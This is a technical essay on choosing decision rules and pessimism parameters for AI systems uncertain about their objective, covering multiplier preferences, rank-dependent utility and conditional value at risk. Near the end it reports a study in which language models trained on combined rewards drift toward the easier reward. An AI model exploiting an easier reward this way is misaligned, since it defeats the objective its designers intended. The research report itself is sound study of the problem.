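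To account for a credence being a guess, a designer could follow the reply and treat distributions over the hypotheses as the models. Suppose the credence on H3 is 0.05 or 0.15, with equal probability. A's expected value is then 66 or 38, B's is about 53 or 45, and C's is close to 29 either way. The exponential rule picks A when θ is above about 29 and B when it is below, and never picks C. At θ = 100 it recommends A, where the previous version recommended B, so a value of θ that suits one version can be badly wrong for the other.

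Hashidate studies a rule that allows doubt about both the probabilities within each distribution and the weights on the distributions, with a separate penalty for each. If the two penalties are equal, the rule is identical to the exponential rule with averaged credences. In the example, a designer who uses a single θ throughout therefore gets the same result as if she were certain of the 0.1. To be more careful about shaky credences than about solid ones, she needs two different penalties and a reason for each. The second penalty may matter little in any case, because only 2.5% of A's variance comes from not knowing the credence on H3. The rest comes from disagreement between the hypotheses.

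### What could fix γ for an artificial agent

A person's φ is a matter of taste, and an economist can try to infer it from their choices. One could also estimate a coefficient from a language model's choices. But *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) notes that post-training, in which developers adapt a model to its tasks, may strengthen or weaken tendencies such as risk aversion. The estimated coefficient might therefore reflect a side effect of training that nobody chose, and that would be a poor reason to keep it.

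The coefficient could also come from the people the agent serves. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, consider how developers might match agents to users' attitudes to risk through imitation learning, prompting or models of users' preferences. They also think developers must decide how far to match users and where to constrain them, so users' attitudes alone don't settle what the coefficient should be. Those attitudes mostly concern gambles over outcomes whose value is clear. Someone who is happy to gamble with money may be much less comfortable with an agent that gambles on a guess about what she values.

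A value of γ taken from one problem is also meaningless in another until the utility scales are matched. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) note in *Ever since Ellsberg* that the ambiguity parameter and the scale of utility enter the smooth specification only as a product, so choices cannot separate them without a convention. In an example from Klibanoff and colleagues, an investor divides a dollar between a safe asset and an ambiguous one. Raising γ from 0 to 2 moves the safe share only from 13% to 16%, and the share reaches 68% only when γ is 200. Utilities in that example differ by little more than 0.1. In the running example, where scores differ by hundreds, a γ of 0.04 is enough to reach maximin's choice.

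*Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2018) proposes an "impartial" theory that takes its attitude to risk from the competing valuations, not from the agent's or designer's taste. It applies that attitude both to ordinary risk about outcomes and to risk about which values are right, whereas expected value is always neutral towards the second kind. Suppose every value hypothesis treats an even gamble between 100 and 0 as equal to a sure 40. An action that scores 100 under one of two equally probable hypotheses and 0 under the other is then also worth about 40, which corresponds to a θ of about 120. The choice of θ is no longer arbitrary, because it rests on a claim about values that people can debate. This works only if the hypotheses include attitudes to risk, which a reward model that outputs only a score does not provide.

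Otherwise the designer has to use her own judgement, and acceptable losses are easier to judge than γ. She can ask how large a loss she would let the system risk under one hypothesis for a gain of 100 under another, equally probable one. An answer of about 93 corresponds to θ = 1,270, 49 to θ = 100, and 17 to θ = 25. Any answer between 17 and 93 leads to choosing B in the running example.

She should then check the answer against less probable losses, because in the exponential form a single θ sets the loss limit at every credence. No gain, however large, can compensate for a loss greater than θ ln(1/p) under a hypothesis with credence p. At θ = 100 the limit is 69 for a credence of one half, 230 for one tenth, and 1,382 for one in a million. Cutting the credence from one tenth to one in a million raises the largest acceptable loss only sixfold. No single θ fits a designer who would refuse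 any action with a one in ten chance of losing 230 but would accept a one in a million chance of losing 5,000 for a good enough return.

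## Worst cases at a price: variational and multiplier preferences

The exponential rule can also be described as evaluating each action with credences chosen by an imagined adversary. The adversary tries to make the action look as bad as possible but incurs a larger penalty the further it moves from the designer's own credences, and θ sets the size of that penalty. On this description, a value of θ is a claim about how wrong the designer's credences could be, and evidence can sometimes bear on that claim.

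### A cost for each distribution

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini published the general form of this idea in 2006 and named it variational preferences. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, writes the score of an action as

min over p of [ (expected value under p) + c(p) ].

The minimum runs over every distribution p on the hypotheses, and c(p) is the penalty for using p, which is never negative and is zero for at least one distribution. The higher a distribution's penalty, the worse the action must do under it for that distribution to affect the score.

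Several familiar rules differ only in their cost function c. If c is zero at the designer's own credences and infinite everywhere else, the adversary cannot choose any other credences, and the score is the expected value. If c is zero inside a credal set and infinite outside it, the score is the lowest expected value over the set, which is maximin. If the credence on H3 ranges from 0.05 to 0.2, maximin lets the adversary choose 0.2 at no cost but excludes 0.21 entirely. A cost that rises gradually beyond 0.2 would remove this abrupt cutoff, but someone would have to decide how steeply it rises.

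A variance penalty also belongs to this family. *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2023) lists several measures of divergence that can serve as penalties. One is half the average squared proportional change in the credences. Multiplying it by θ gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2θ, as long as none of the adversary's credences would have to be negative. For the safeguard E, which scores 200 under H3 and 0 otherwise, the formula requires a negative credence on H3 whenever θ is below 180, so it can rank E below doing nothing. Not letting the credence fall below zero prevents this mistake.

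Variational preferences rest on a weaker version of certainty independence, one of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for maximin. The weaker axiom requires only that when two acts are mixed with a constant act, replacing that constant with another in the same proportions doesn't change their ranking. Changing the proportions can change the ranking. Since mixing in more of a constant brings each act's outcomes closer together, the weaker axiom allows a person to be cautious when the stakes are high and nearly neutral when they are low.

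### Charging by KL divergence

In 2001 the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a specific cost. They had taken the idea from robust control theory, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to work even when the model of the system is wrong. Their cost is θ times the KL divergence from a reference distribution q, which here holds the designer's credences:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q).

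The divergence is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. Economists call the resulting rule multiplier preferences.

To find the adversary's best choice, let v be the action's value under each hypothesis, let Z be the average of e^(−v/θ) under q, and define

p* = q × e^(−v/θ) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives ln(p*/q) = −v/θ − ln Z. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence shows that, for any distribution p,

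(expected value under p) + θ KL(p‖q) = −θ ln Z + θ KL(p‖p*).

The first term on the right does not depend on p. The second is never negative and equals zero only when p is p*. The lowest possible total is therefore −θ ln Z, or

−θ ln E[exp(−value/θ)],

which is the exponential rule again, and a formula that researchers also apply to sets of reward models. The adversary reaches this minimum by choosing p*, the tilted probabilities, which multiply each credence by e^(−v/θ) and rescale the results to add up to 1. Hypotheses under which the action does badly gain weight.

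With θ = 100, the running example gives these results.

| Action | Tilted credences on H1, H2, H3 | Expected value under them | Price paid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.19, 0.17, 0.64 | −101.4 | 86.5 | −14.9 |
| B | 0.52, 0.29, 0.19 | 41.7 | 4.0 | 45.7 |
| C | 0.59, 0.30, 0.11 | 28.9 | 0.05 | 29.0 |

Against A, the adversary raises the credence on H3 from 0.10 to 0.64, which incurs a penalty of 86.5 but lowers the expected value by 153. Against B, the adversary can lower the expected value much less, so it raises the credence only to 0.19. Against C, it barely changes the credence. B has the highest score.

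As with maximin's least favourable prior, we can check whether the chosen action also maximizes expected value under its tilted credences. Under those for B, the expected values are about 25 for A, 42 for B and 28 for C, so an expected value maximizer who gave H3 a credence of 0.19 would also choose B. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, describe a similar equivalence between a robust planner and a Bayesian who believes the worst-case model. The match can fail when there are only a few actions to choose from. At θ = 30, the rule still picks B, but C has a higher expected value under B's tilted credences.

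### Setting a radius instead of a price

A designer could also let the adversary choose, without penalty, any distribution whose divergence from the reference is at most a radius κ. The rule is then maximin over that credal set. Economists call these constraint preferences. According to Hansen and Sargent, an action's score under this rule is the maximum, over all θ, of its multiplier score minus θκ. Each radius therefore implies a value of θ, but that value varies from one action to another.

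With κ = 0.04, the adversary can raise the credence on H3 to about 0.19 against any of the three actions. The lowest expected values are about 25 for A, 42 for B and 28 for C, and the implied values of θ are about 370, 100 and 13, respectively. B again scores highest, but A no longer scores below zero, because a large potential loss does not allow the adversary a larger distortion.

The difference is greatest for very unlikely hypotheses. At θ = 100, a score of −3,000 under a one-in-a-million hypothesis lowered an action's value below −1,600. With κ = 0.04, the adversary can raise that hypothesis's credence only to about 0.5%, so an action that scores 0 under every other hypothesis is valued at about −16. A designer who wants some protection against bad hypotheses without letting the least likely ones determine every choice will probably prefer the radius.

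The radius is also easier to reuse across problems because, unlike θ, it does not depend on the scale of value. Applied economists still mostly use θ because its closed form is easier to work with.

### Strzalecki's axioms

Variational preferences allow almost any cost function, so choosing KL divergence needs a justification. Strzalecki found one in Savage's sure-thing principle. He proved that if at least three hypotheses matter to a person's choices, her preferences are multiplier preferences exactly when they satisfy the variational axioms, a technical continuity condition and the sure-thing principle.

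1. The variational axioms imply that adding the same number to every entry in the table leaves all rankings unchanged.
2. With the sure-thing principle added, the score must be a credence-weighted average of φ(v) for some increasing, concave function φ.

As in the smooth model, φ can then only be linear or exponential. The linear case is expected value, and by the closed form above, the exponential case is a minimum with a KL penalty. No other penalty function satisfies the sure-thing principle, so a designer who penalizes the adversary by another measure of divergence gives up that principle.

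Multiplier preferences keep the sure-thing principle, so they cannot produce the choices Ellsberg described for his three-colour urn if the colours are the hypotheses, because those choices violate the principle. This may seem odd in a rule meant for ambiguity. Strzalecki uses a different experiment of Ellsberg's, with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. People generally don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the known urn. Multiplier preferences reproduce this because the adversary can tilt only the unknown odds.

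The difference in value between the two bets gives θ. Suppose a bet scores 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses. It is worth 50 on the known urn. On the unknown urn, with equal credence in red and black, it is worth 48.8 if θ is 1,000, 38.0 if θ is 100, and 16.9 if θ is 25. For bets in money, Strzalecki needs two measurements. The sure amount a person would accept in place of the known bet shows how her utility curves, and the sure amount she would accept in place of the unknown bet then gives θ. Bets on the unknown urn alone would not be enough to find θ, because a person with a finite θ makes the same choices there as an expected utility maximizer with a more sharply curved utility function.

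Like Gilboa and Schmeidler's credal set, a θ measured this way only records the pessimism a person already has.

### Detection error probabilities

Backus and colleagues ask whether preferences like these are "an excuse for free parameters". In the best-known attempt to limit the choice of θ, Anderson and colleagues argue that people with limited data should guard against alternatives that are hard to distinguish from their reference model using that data, and can dismiss the rest. To set θ, one works out the worst-case distribution that a candidate value implies and how often a statistical test would confuse that distribution with the reference.

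They applied this to the stock market. Shares have historically earned much more than safe bonds, and standard models can explain the gap only if people are far more averse to risk than their other choices suggest. Doubt about the model of economic growth might explain the gap instead, provided the doubt is reasonable. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture based on a 2009 paper by Barillas, Hansen and Sargent, goes through the computation.

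1. In the reference model, consumption grows each quarter at a steady rate plus a random shock. On a suitable scale, the shock ε has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Suppose a shock of ε changes a person's long-run value by λε. The adversary then multiplies the probability density of ε by a factor proportional to e^(−λε/θ). The result is another normal distribution with the same spread and a mean of w = −λ/θ.
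3. Over T quarters, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the worst case and the reference is the sum of wε − w²/2. It has a variance of w²T, and its mean is −w²T/2 if the reference is true and +w²T/2 if the worst case is true.
4. A test that starts with equal confidence in the two models picks the worst case when this sum is positive. Whichever model is true, the test is wrong with probability Φ(−|w|√T/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.
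5. Fixing this error rate determines w, and w determines θ.

At an error rate of one half, the models cannot be distinguished using the data, and at a rate near zero, the worst case would quickly be detectable. For 235 quarters of postwar US data and an error rate of 10%, |w| is 2 × 1.28/√235, or 0.167. If shocks to consumption are permanent, λ is about 1 and θ is about 6.0. If they fade by 2% a quarter, λ is about 0.2 and θ is about 1.2. Because the same amount of doubt corresponds to very different values of θ, QuantEcon recommends holding the error rate fixed when comparing models. Anderson and colleagues similarly conclude that θ can stay constant between environments if it measures dislike of risk, but not if it measures doubt about a model.

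For a sample of 200 quarters, they calculated how the error rate falls as the worst case moves away from the reference. They also derived an upper bound on the error rate, because exact rates are hard to compute for complicated models.

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Upper bound on the error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.389 | 0.240 |
| 0.20 | 0.184 | 0.079 |
| 0.30 | 0.053 | 0.017 |
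| 0.40 | 0.009 | 0.002 |

Anderson and colleagues regard shifts somewhat below 0.2 as difficult to detect and a shift of 0.4 as easy, which puts the dividing line at an error rate of around 10%. QuantEcon uses 10% and calls it conservative. The figure is a convention, like the 5% threshold for statistical significance, and no theorem singles it out. Explaining the whole historical advantage of shares through doubt would take an error rate of about 3%, so economists who want that explanation have a motive to accept a rate below 10%. A researcher who aims for 10% using the bound instead of the exact rate ends up with a true error rate below 4% and more pessimism than intended.

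The method still improves on picking θ directly, because an error rate means the same thing in every problem and a fixed error rate allows less pessimism as evidence accumulates. Four times as much data halves the permitted shift and doubles θ. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they kept their test simple. It compares only two models, gives them equal prior probability, and treats the two possible errors as equally serious. The last assumption is a poor fit for AI, since mistaking a disastrous objective for a harmless one is usually much worse than the reverse.

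### What the test needs from uncertain objectives

The test needs observations whose probabilities differ between the reference and the worst case. Growth figures arrive every quarter, but there is no comparable series showing which value hypotheses turned out to be right. A system with many users might provide similar data if each user's values fit H1, H2 or H3 and the designer eventually learned which. She could then treat her credences as frequencies and test them.

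At θ = 100, the adversary's credence on H3 is 0.64 against A and 0.19 against B. Four users would be enough to distinguish 0.64 from 0.10 with an error rate below 10%, but distinguishing 0.19 from 0.10 would take about 90. A designer with records of 90 users who checks only the recommended action might therefore find θ = 100 reasonable, even though A was rejected because of a worst case she could rule out with those records. She should also check the worst case for the rejected actions, or use a radius, which limits the adversary's credence on H3 to a similar level for every action.

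Most designers face a single objective and have no such records. Without data, the test can do no better than chance at telling any two distributions apart, so every worst case passes, including one that puts all probability on H3. The method then sets no limit on pessimism and allows plain maximin.

More data helps only if the hypotheses predict different results. If H1 and H3 predict the same human judgements of ordinary outputs, the error rate stays at one half even after ten thousand judgements. About 40 judgements would reduce it to 10% if H1 predicted that people prefer the first of two options 60% of the time and H3 predicted 40%. Questions about unusual actions are more likely to separate the hypotheses. Their answers would also change the credence in H3 directly, which is probably more valuable than a better-justified θ.

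### Doubting the credences and doubting the hypotheses

A single θ can also conflate two worries. Hansen and Sargent (2019), in *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous*, describe an investor who doesn't know which of several models is best and suspects that all of them are wrong. Hansen and Sargent (2023) call doubt about the models' probabilities ambiguity and doubt about each model's predictions misspecification. They argue that when the unknown states are the models themselves, Strzalecki's axioms express only ambiguity, although fear of misspecification inspired the original rule. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, separate the two for decisions made over time.

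The 2023 paper gives each concern its own penalty weight, θ₁ or θ₂. If both penalties use KL divergence, the calculation has two steps. Within each hypothesis, the designer replaces the average value over possible outcomes with −θ₁ ln E[exp(−value/θ₁)]. She then combines the results across hypotheses with the same formula, using her credences and θ₂. If θ₁ = θ₂, the two steps reduce to a single exponential rule, as with Hashidate's two penalties.

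Suppose A's score of 100 under H1 is the average of an 80% chance of 150 and a 20% chance of −100, and that every other entry in the table is certain. If θ₁ is 100, the score under H1 falls to about 33. A's expected value then drops from 52 to about 11.5, even if the designer trusts her credences completely, and B ranks higher with 49.

The distinction matters for calibration because setting θ₁ and θ₂ takes different evidence. Tests of a system can show how often an action leads to each outcome, so detection error probabilities are a plausible way to set θ₁. To set θ₂, the designer again needs evidence about which hypothesis is right. *Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time* (2011) uses statistical detection to calibrate both kinds of doubt, but for a person who faces them repeatedly. Another version in the 2023 paper, which keeps the credences within a radius of the reference credences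 and penalizes deviations in the predictions, may fit a one-off objective better.

Neither penalty protects against a value hypothesis that has been left out, because the KL penalty for giving weight to a hypothesis with zero credence is infinite. Hansen and Sargent point out that even a very flexible prior over infinitely many models gives zero probability to a substantial share of the possibilities. Their penalty for misspecification avoids this by letting the adversary distort the odds of outcomes in ways that no listed model describes. But in a decision table, the listed hypotheses still assign the values of those outcomes, and changing the odds won't reveal a value that all of them get wrong.

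When no data can determine the penalty parameters, Hansen and Sargent suggest varying them and studying how the worst-case distributions change. In the running example, with one penalty parameter on the credences, the adversary's credence on H3 changes as follows.

| θ | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 300 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.34 |

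The rule picks B in every row. The designer may have no opinion about whether θ should be 1,000 or 50, but she can judge whether the credence in H3 might be 0.13 instead of 0.10. If she thinks it easily could be, she already has enough reason to avoid A, which loses its lead in expected value when that credence reaches about 0.115.

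## Weights by rank: ordered weighted averaging and rank-dependent utility

The adversary in multiplier preferences moves more credence onto hypotheses with larger losses. Another family of rules sets the weights using only each loss's position in the action's list of values, sorted from worst to best.

### Ordered weighted averaging

*On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking* (Yager, 1988) proposed the simplest version. This rule sorts an action's values from worst to best, multiplies each by a weight for its position, and adds the results. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. With three hypotheses, the weights 1, 0, 0 give maximin, three equal weights give the plain average, and α, 0, 1 − α give Hurwicz's rule. Weights that fall from the worst position to the best, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, give a rule between the average and maximin.

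These weights don't reflect credences, so the result depends on how the designer lists her hypotheses. With equal weights, the running example gives the following scores.

| Hypotheses listed | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, H2, H3 | −20 | 30 | 26.7 | B |
| H3 listed twice | −65 | 17.5 | 25 | C |
| H1 listed five times | 48.6 | 47.1 | 28.6 | A |

In the second row, the designer has listed the same worry twice, perhaps in different words, and the rule now makes the same choice as maximin. In the third, five near-identical variants of her favourite hypothesis are enough to make it choose A. Duplicates can change the choice when rank weights count the values between the worst and the best, but they don't affect maximin or Hurwicz's rule, because a duplicate changes neither the worst value nor the best.

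### Bringing the credences back

One possible repair is to multiply each value by f(credence) for some function f. Quiggin (2022) reports in *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty* that the economist Handa proposed this in 1977, and that the *Journal of Political Economy* received many comments pointing out the flaw. Suppose f(p) = p² and the credences in H1, H2 and H3 are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A guaranteed 100 scores 100. An action worth 100 under H1, 101 under H2 and 102 under H3 is never worse, but it scores 0.36 × 100 + 0.09 × 101 + 0.01 × 102, or about 46.

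Quiggin's 1982 solution was to let an outcome's weight depend on its rank as well as its probability. In his example, a worker's wage is equally likely to be any amount, to the cent, from $20,000.01 to $21,000. The worker also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning a job that pays $1 million a year. Each possible wage has the same probability as the prize, but it seems reasonable to give the prize a different weight.

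Economists now call the theory rank-dependent utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak later arrived at a formally identical rule, and her way of writing it is the easiest to follow:

score = worst value + Σ (step up to the next value) × r(credence on doing at least that well).

The curve r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the score is the expected value. If r(p) = p², a step reached with credence 0.9 gets weight 0.81, and one reached with credence 0.6 gets weight 0.36. A then scores −200 + 240 × 0.81 + 60 × 0.36 = 16, B scores 40.3 and C scores 28.1, so the rule picks B. Splitting H3 into two copies with credence 0.05 each doesn't change the scores, because the credence on reaching each step stays the same.

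Among curves of the form p^k, the rule picks A for k below about 1.1, B for k between about 1.1 and 4.1, and C for larger k. Other curves give the other rules. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that a curve that stays at 0 until p reaches 1 gives maximin, and one that is flat between the two ends gives Hurwicz's rule. A straight line that climbs to 1 − ε and then jumps to 1 gives the mixture of expected value and maximin. In *Choice under Uncertainty with the Best and Worst in Mind*, Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant (2003) axiomatized a version of this curve with a jump at each end, which also gives extra weight to the best case.

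A, B and C all do best under H1 and worst under H3, so their scores under r(p) = p² equal their expected values with credences of 0.36, 0.45 and 0.19 in H1, H2 and H3. The safeguard E yields 200 under H3 and 0 otherwise, so H3 is its best case. Its score is 200 × r(0.1) = 2, which gives H3 an effective credence of 0.01 instead of 0.19. Together A and E score 54, but separately they score 16 and 2. A system that scores its choices one at a time will therefore undervalue safeguards badly, as it would with maximin over a credal set.

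### Whether a curve can be rational

Quiggin wanted to describe how people choose, while Buchak argues that choosing this way is rational. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) gives the example of a person deciding between a dull job with a utility of 4 and a start-up with four possible results.

| Result of the start-up | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.2 | 1 |
| Moderate success | 0.5 | 4 |
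| Great success | 0.29 | 6 |
| Amazing success | 0.01 | 7 |

The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, slightly higher than the job's. With r(p) = p², its value falls to 3.10. Buchak argues that a person pursuing her goals has to decide how much a benefit counts when she will get it in only some of the possible cases. Probabilities and utilities don't determine this, and weighting each benefit in proportion to its probability is only one way to decide.

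She also proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy a set of axioms weaker than those for expected utility has a unique r. Like Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem about credal sets, this describes the attitude a person already has, without showing which attitude to adopt. Quiggin's original axioms also implied that a probability of one half must keep a weight of one half, which would rule out r(p) = p². Later versions dropped that restriction, so their axioms fix only the ends of the curve.

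One good argument for adjusting the weights instead of the values is a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, cited in Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality*, which strongly suggests that a curved utility function cannot fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion. Under the exponential rule, a designer who turns down an even chance of losing 10 or gaining 11 must have a θ below about 110, so she must also refuse an even chance of losing 77, however large the possible gain. With rank weights, r(½) = 0.47 is enough for her to refuse the first gamble, but she would accept the second for any gain above 87.

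### When the credences themselves are shaky

Applying a curve r to credences cannot produce Ellsberg's pattern, because a more probable bet never scores below a less probable one with the same prize, whatever the shape of r. Like the exponential rule applied directly to the hypotheses, this method treats a guessed credence the same as a well-supported one of the same size.

Schmeidler's *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989) removes this limit by replacing r(credence) with a capacity, which assigns a number to every set of hypotheses. The number can't fall as a set grows, but the numbers for disjoint sets need not sum to the number for their union. In Ellsberg's urn, one could give red 1/3, black and yellow 1/6 each, black-or-yellow 2/3, and red-or-yellow 1/2. Bet I then beats bet II, and IV beats III. The numbers for red and its complement sum to 1, but those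 for black and its complement sum to only 2/3 because black is ambiguous. Ghirardato and Marinacci prove that, for an ambiguity-averse person, an event is unambiguous exactly when its number and its complement's sum to 1. They warn that their measure of ambiguity aversion also includes any tendency to discount known probabilities, because choices can't separate the two without a device whose odds everyone accepts.

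This rule, Choquet expected utility, keeps the independence axiom only for acts that never rank two hypotheses in opposite orders, such as A and B but not A and E. The theory does not specify the weights, so the decision maker must choose six numbers by judgement for three hypotheses and 1,022 for ten.

### Conditional value at risk

At the other extreme, conditional value at risk has one easily explained parameter, τ. The rule averages an action's values over the worst share τ of the credence. For B with τ = 0.5, the worst half consists of all the credence in H3 and H2 plus 0.1 of credence from H1, so the score is (0.1 × −20 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 60)/0.5 = 38. The rule is equivalent to expected value at τ = 1 and to maximin when τ is small enough. In the running example, it picks A when τ is above 0.925, B when τ is between 0.3 and 0.925, and C when τ is below 0.3.

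A formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev gives the same score without sorting. For each threshold t, it divides the average shortfall below t by τ and subtracts the result from t. The score is the highest value this gives over all thresholds. For B, the best threshold is 60 and the average shortfall is 11, so the score is again 60 − 11/0.5 = 38. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this formula to limit constraint violations when a model's parameters are uncertain, which is close to using it across value hypotheses.

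The rule can also be read as protection against an adversary who reweights the hypotheses but cannot multiply any credence by more than 1/τ. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this worst-case reading to errors in a model of the environment. Setting τ = 0.5 amounts to claiming that no credence is too low by more than a factor of two. In the running example, B is the right choice for anyone who thinks the maximum factor is between about 1.08 and 3.3. Choosing the factor is still a judgement, but it is about the credences, and other people can argue about it.

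A drawback is that values outside the worst share don't count. At τ = 0.3, raising B's score under H1 from 60 to 6,000 wouldn't change its overall score, and the safeguard E would tie with doing nothing. Curves that rise everywhere avoid this. One such curve, r(p) = p², gives the average of conditional value at risk over every share from 0 to 1, weighting each share in proportion to its size.

### What a curve can express, and what it costs

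Suppose an action does worst under one hypothesis. The table shows how much weight that hypothesis gets at different credences.

| Rule | Credence 0.1 | Credence 0.01 | Credence one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with ε = 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.109 | 0.1 |
| r(p) = p² | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.000002 |
| Conditional value at risk, τ = 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.000002 |
| r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p) | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

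The first two rules give H3 the same weight, but their weights on a one-in-a-million hypothesis differ by a factor of about 50,000. A designer who sets ε or τ by thinking about a one in ten chance also fixes how she treats remote ones, probably without noticing. A weighting curve lets her set the two separately. The last row is a compromise that gives remote disasters more weight than their credences but doesn't let them dominate.

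The drawback is that she must justify the curve's whole shape. The choice between A, B and C depends only on r(0.9) and r(0.6), and she can infer little about r(0.999999) from evidence about those two points. Armendt also discusses whether one curve should apply to all of an agent's decisions. If it shouldn't, the designer needs a reason for each curve.

Steep curves also weaken the guarantees for learning from limited data. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, study learning from logged decisions under many risk measures, including these. They prove that the loss from limited data shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as it does for expected reward. But their error bound is proportional to the curve's steepest slope. For conditional value at risk that slope is 1/τ, so at τ = 0.1 the bound is ten times as large as for expected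 value. The curve in the last row is too steep for the guarantee to apply.

Multiplying every value by the same positive number never changes a rank-based choice, so no weighting curve can set a limit on the size of a loss. This prevents the exponential rule's mistake of choosing A in a hundred small copies of the table. But a rule that refuses a one in ten chance of losing 230, whatever the gain, must also refuse a one in ten chance of losing 1, whatever the gain.

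### Combining objectives in practice

Researchers mostly use rank weights to divide benefits between people. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the generalized Gini welfare function, an ordered weighted average whose weights decrease from the worst-off user to the best-off. Ignoring credences makes sense in this setting because each user is one person and should count once.

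*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same function to a policy's average returns rather than to the returns of each run. Suppose the lower return has weight 0.75 and the higher has weight 0.25, and a policy gives 10 to one of two users, chosen by a coin toss. Every run scores 2.5, but each user's average return is 5, so the policy scores 5. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from teachers with conflicting preferences, reports Gini welfare only as a diagnostic and calls the choice of welfare function a normative question.

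Language model training usually relies on simpler combinations. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists fixed and changing weighted sums, constraints, and methods that focus on the objective furthest from its target. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) argues that an average can hide one extremely low reward, and reports better-aligned models after transforming each reward according to its value rather than its rank. The choice of combination may matter less when several reward models measure the same thing. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that averaging such models, taking the worst case and other combinations performed similarly.

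When the rewards measure different things, the choice can matter a lot. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on correctness plus a second, easier-to-earn reward, either for answers under 200 tokens or for negative final answers. The table shows the share of problems that two sizes of Qwen3 solved within four attempts.

| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
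|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Average of the two | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 other | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Gated reward | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

They prove, in a simplified model, that any rule which treats the two rewards alike and gives some credit for earning just one will drive training towards the easier one. This includes every ordered weighted average that puts some weight on the better reward. The theorem does not cover the minimum, but the minimum also did badly, so intermediate rank weights would probably not have helped.

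The weighted sum worked in one of four settings. The training algorithm compares responses to the same prompt and divides their rewards by the group's standard deviation. If none of the responses is correct, rewards of 0 and 0.1 therefore have the same effect as rewards of 0 and 1, however small a weight the designer chose. A pessimism strength that looks safe can thus have a different effect once the training algorithm rescales the rewards.

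The gated reward gives no credit for an incorrect answer, half credit for a correct answer alone, and full credit for a correct answer that also earns the second reward. Conditional value at risk gives the same scores if correctness has a credence of 0.9, the other reward has 0.1, and τ is 0.2. An incorrect answer scores 0 because the whole worst fifth is 0, and a correct answer that misses the second reward scores 0.5 because half of the worst fifth is 0. Li and colleagues' proof that training then favours correctness holds for any partial credit between zero and full credit, and so for any τ above 0.1 and up to 0.9. In theory, the exact τ within this range hardly matters for these two rewards, provided that the designer knows which reward deserves most of the credence. Li and colleagues choose that reward by training on each one alone and picking the one that changes the model least, and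 they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a match with the true objective.

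## Rules that return a set of permissible actions

A rule that must recommend one action when the evidence doesn't single one out needs a parameter that sets how pessimistic it is. If a designer asks only which actions she can rule out, she needs a credal set but no such parameter. Several actions may remain, however, and the rule does not rank them.

### E-admissibility and maximality

E-admissibility, the best-known rule of this kind, goes back to Levi's *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974). It permits an action if that action has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the credal set. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) uses a weaker test, maximality, which permits an action unless some other single action has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Every E-admissible action is also maximal, because under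 at least one distribution no other action has a higher expected value. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares both rules with several others.

In the running example, suppose the credence on H3 could be anything from 0.02 to 0.3, with H1 still twice as probable as H2.

| Action | Expected value if the credence on H3 is 0.02 | Expected value if it is 0.3 | Credences on H3 at which the action is best |
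|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74.4 | −4 | below about 0.115 |
| B | 55.1 | 33.7 | above about 0.115 |
| C | 29.8 | 27 | none |
| D (do nothing) | 0 | 0 | none |

Both rules permit A and B because each has the highest expected value somewhere in the range. B beats C by 25 points at one end and by nearly 7 at the other. Expected values change linearly between the ends, so B beats C throughout, and both rules reject C. They reject D for the same reason. Maximin over the same set picks only B.

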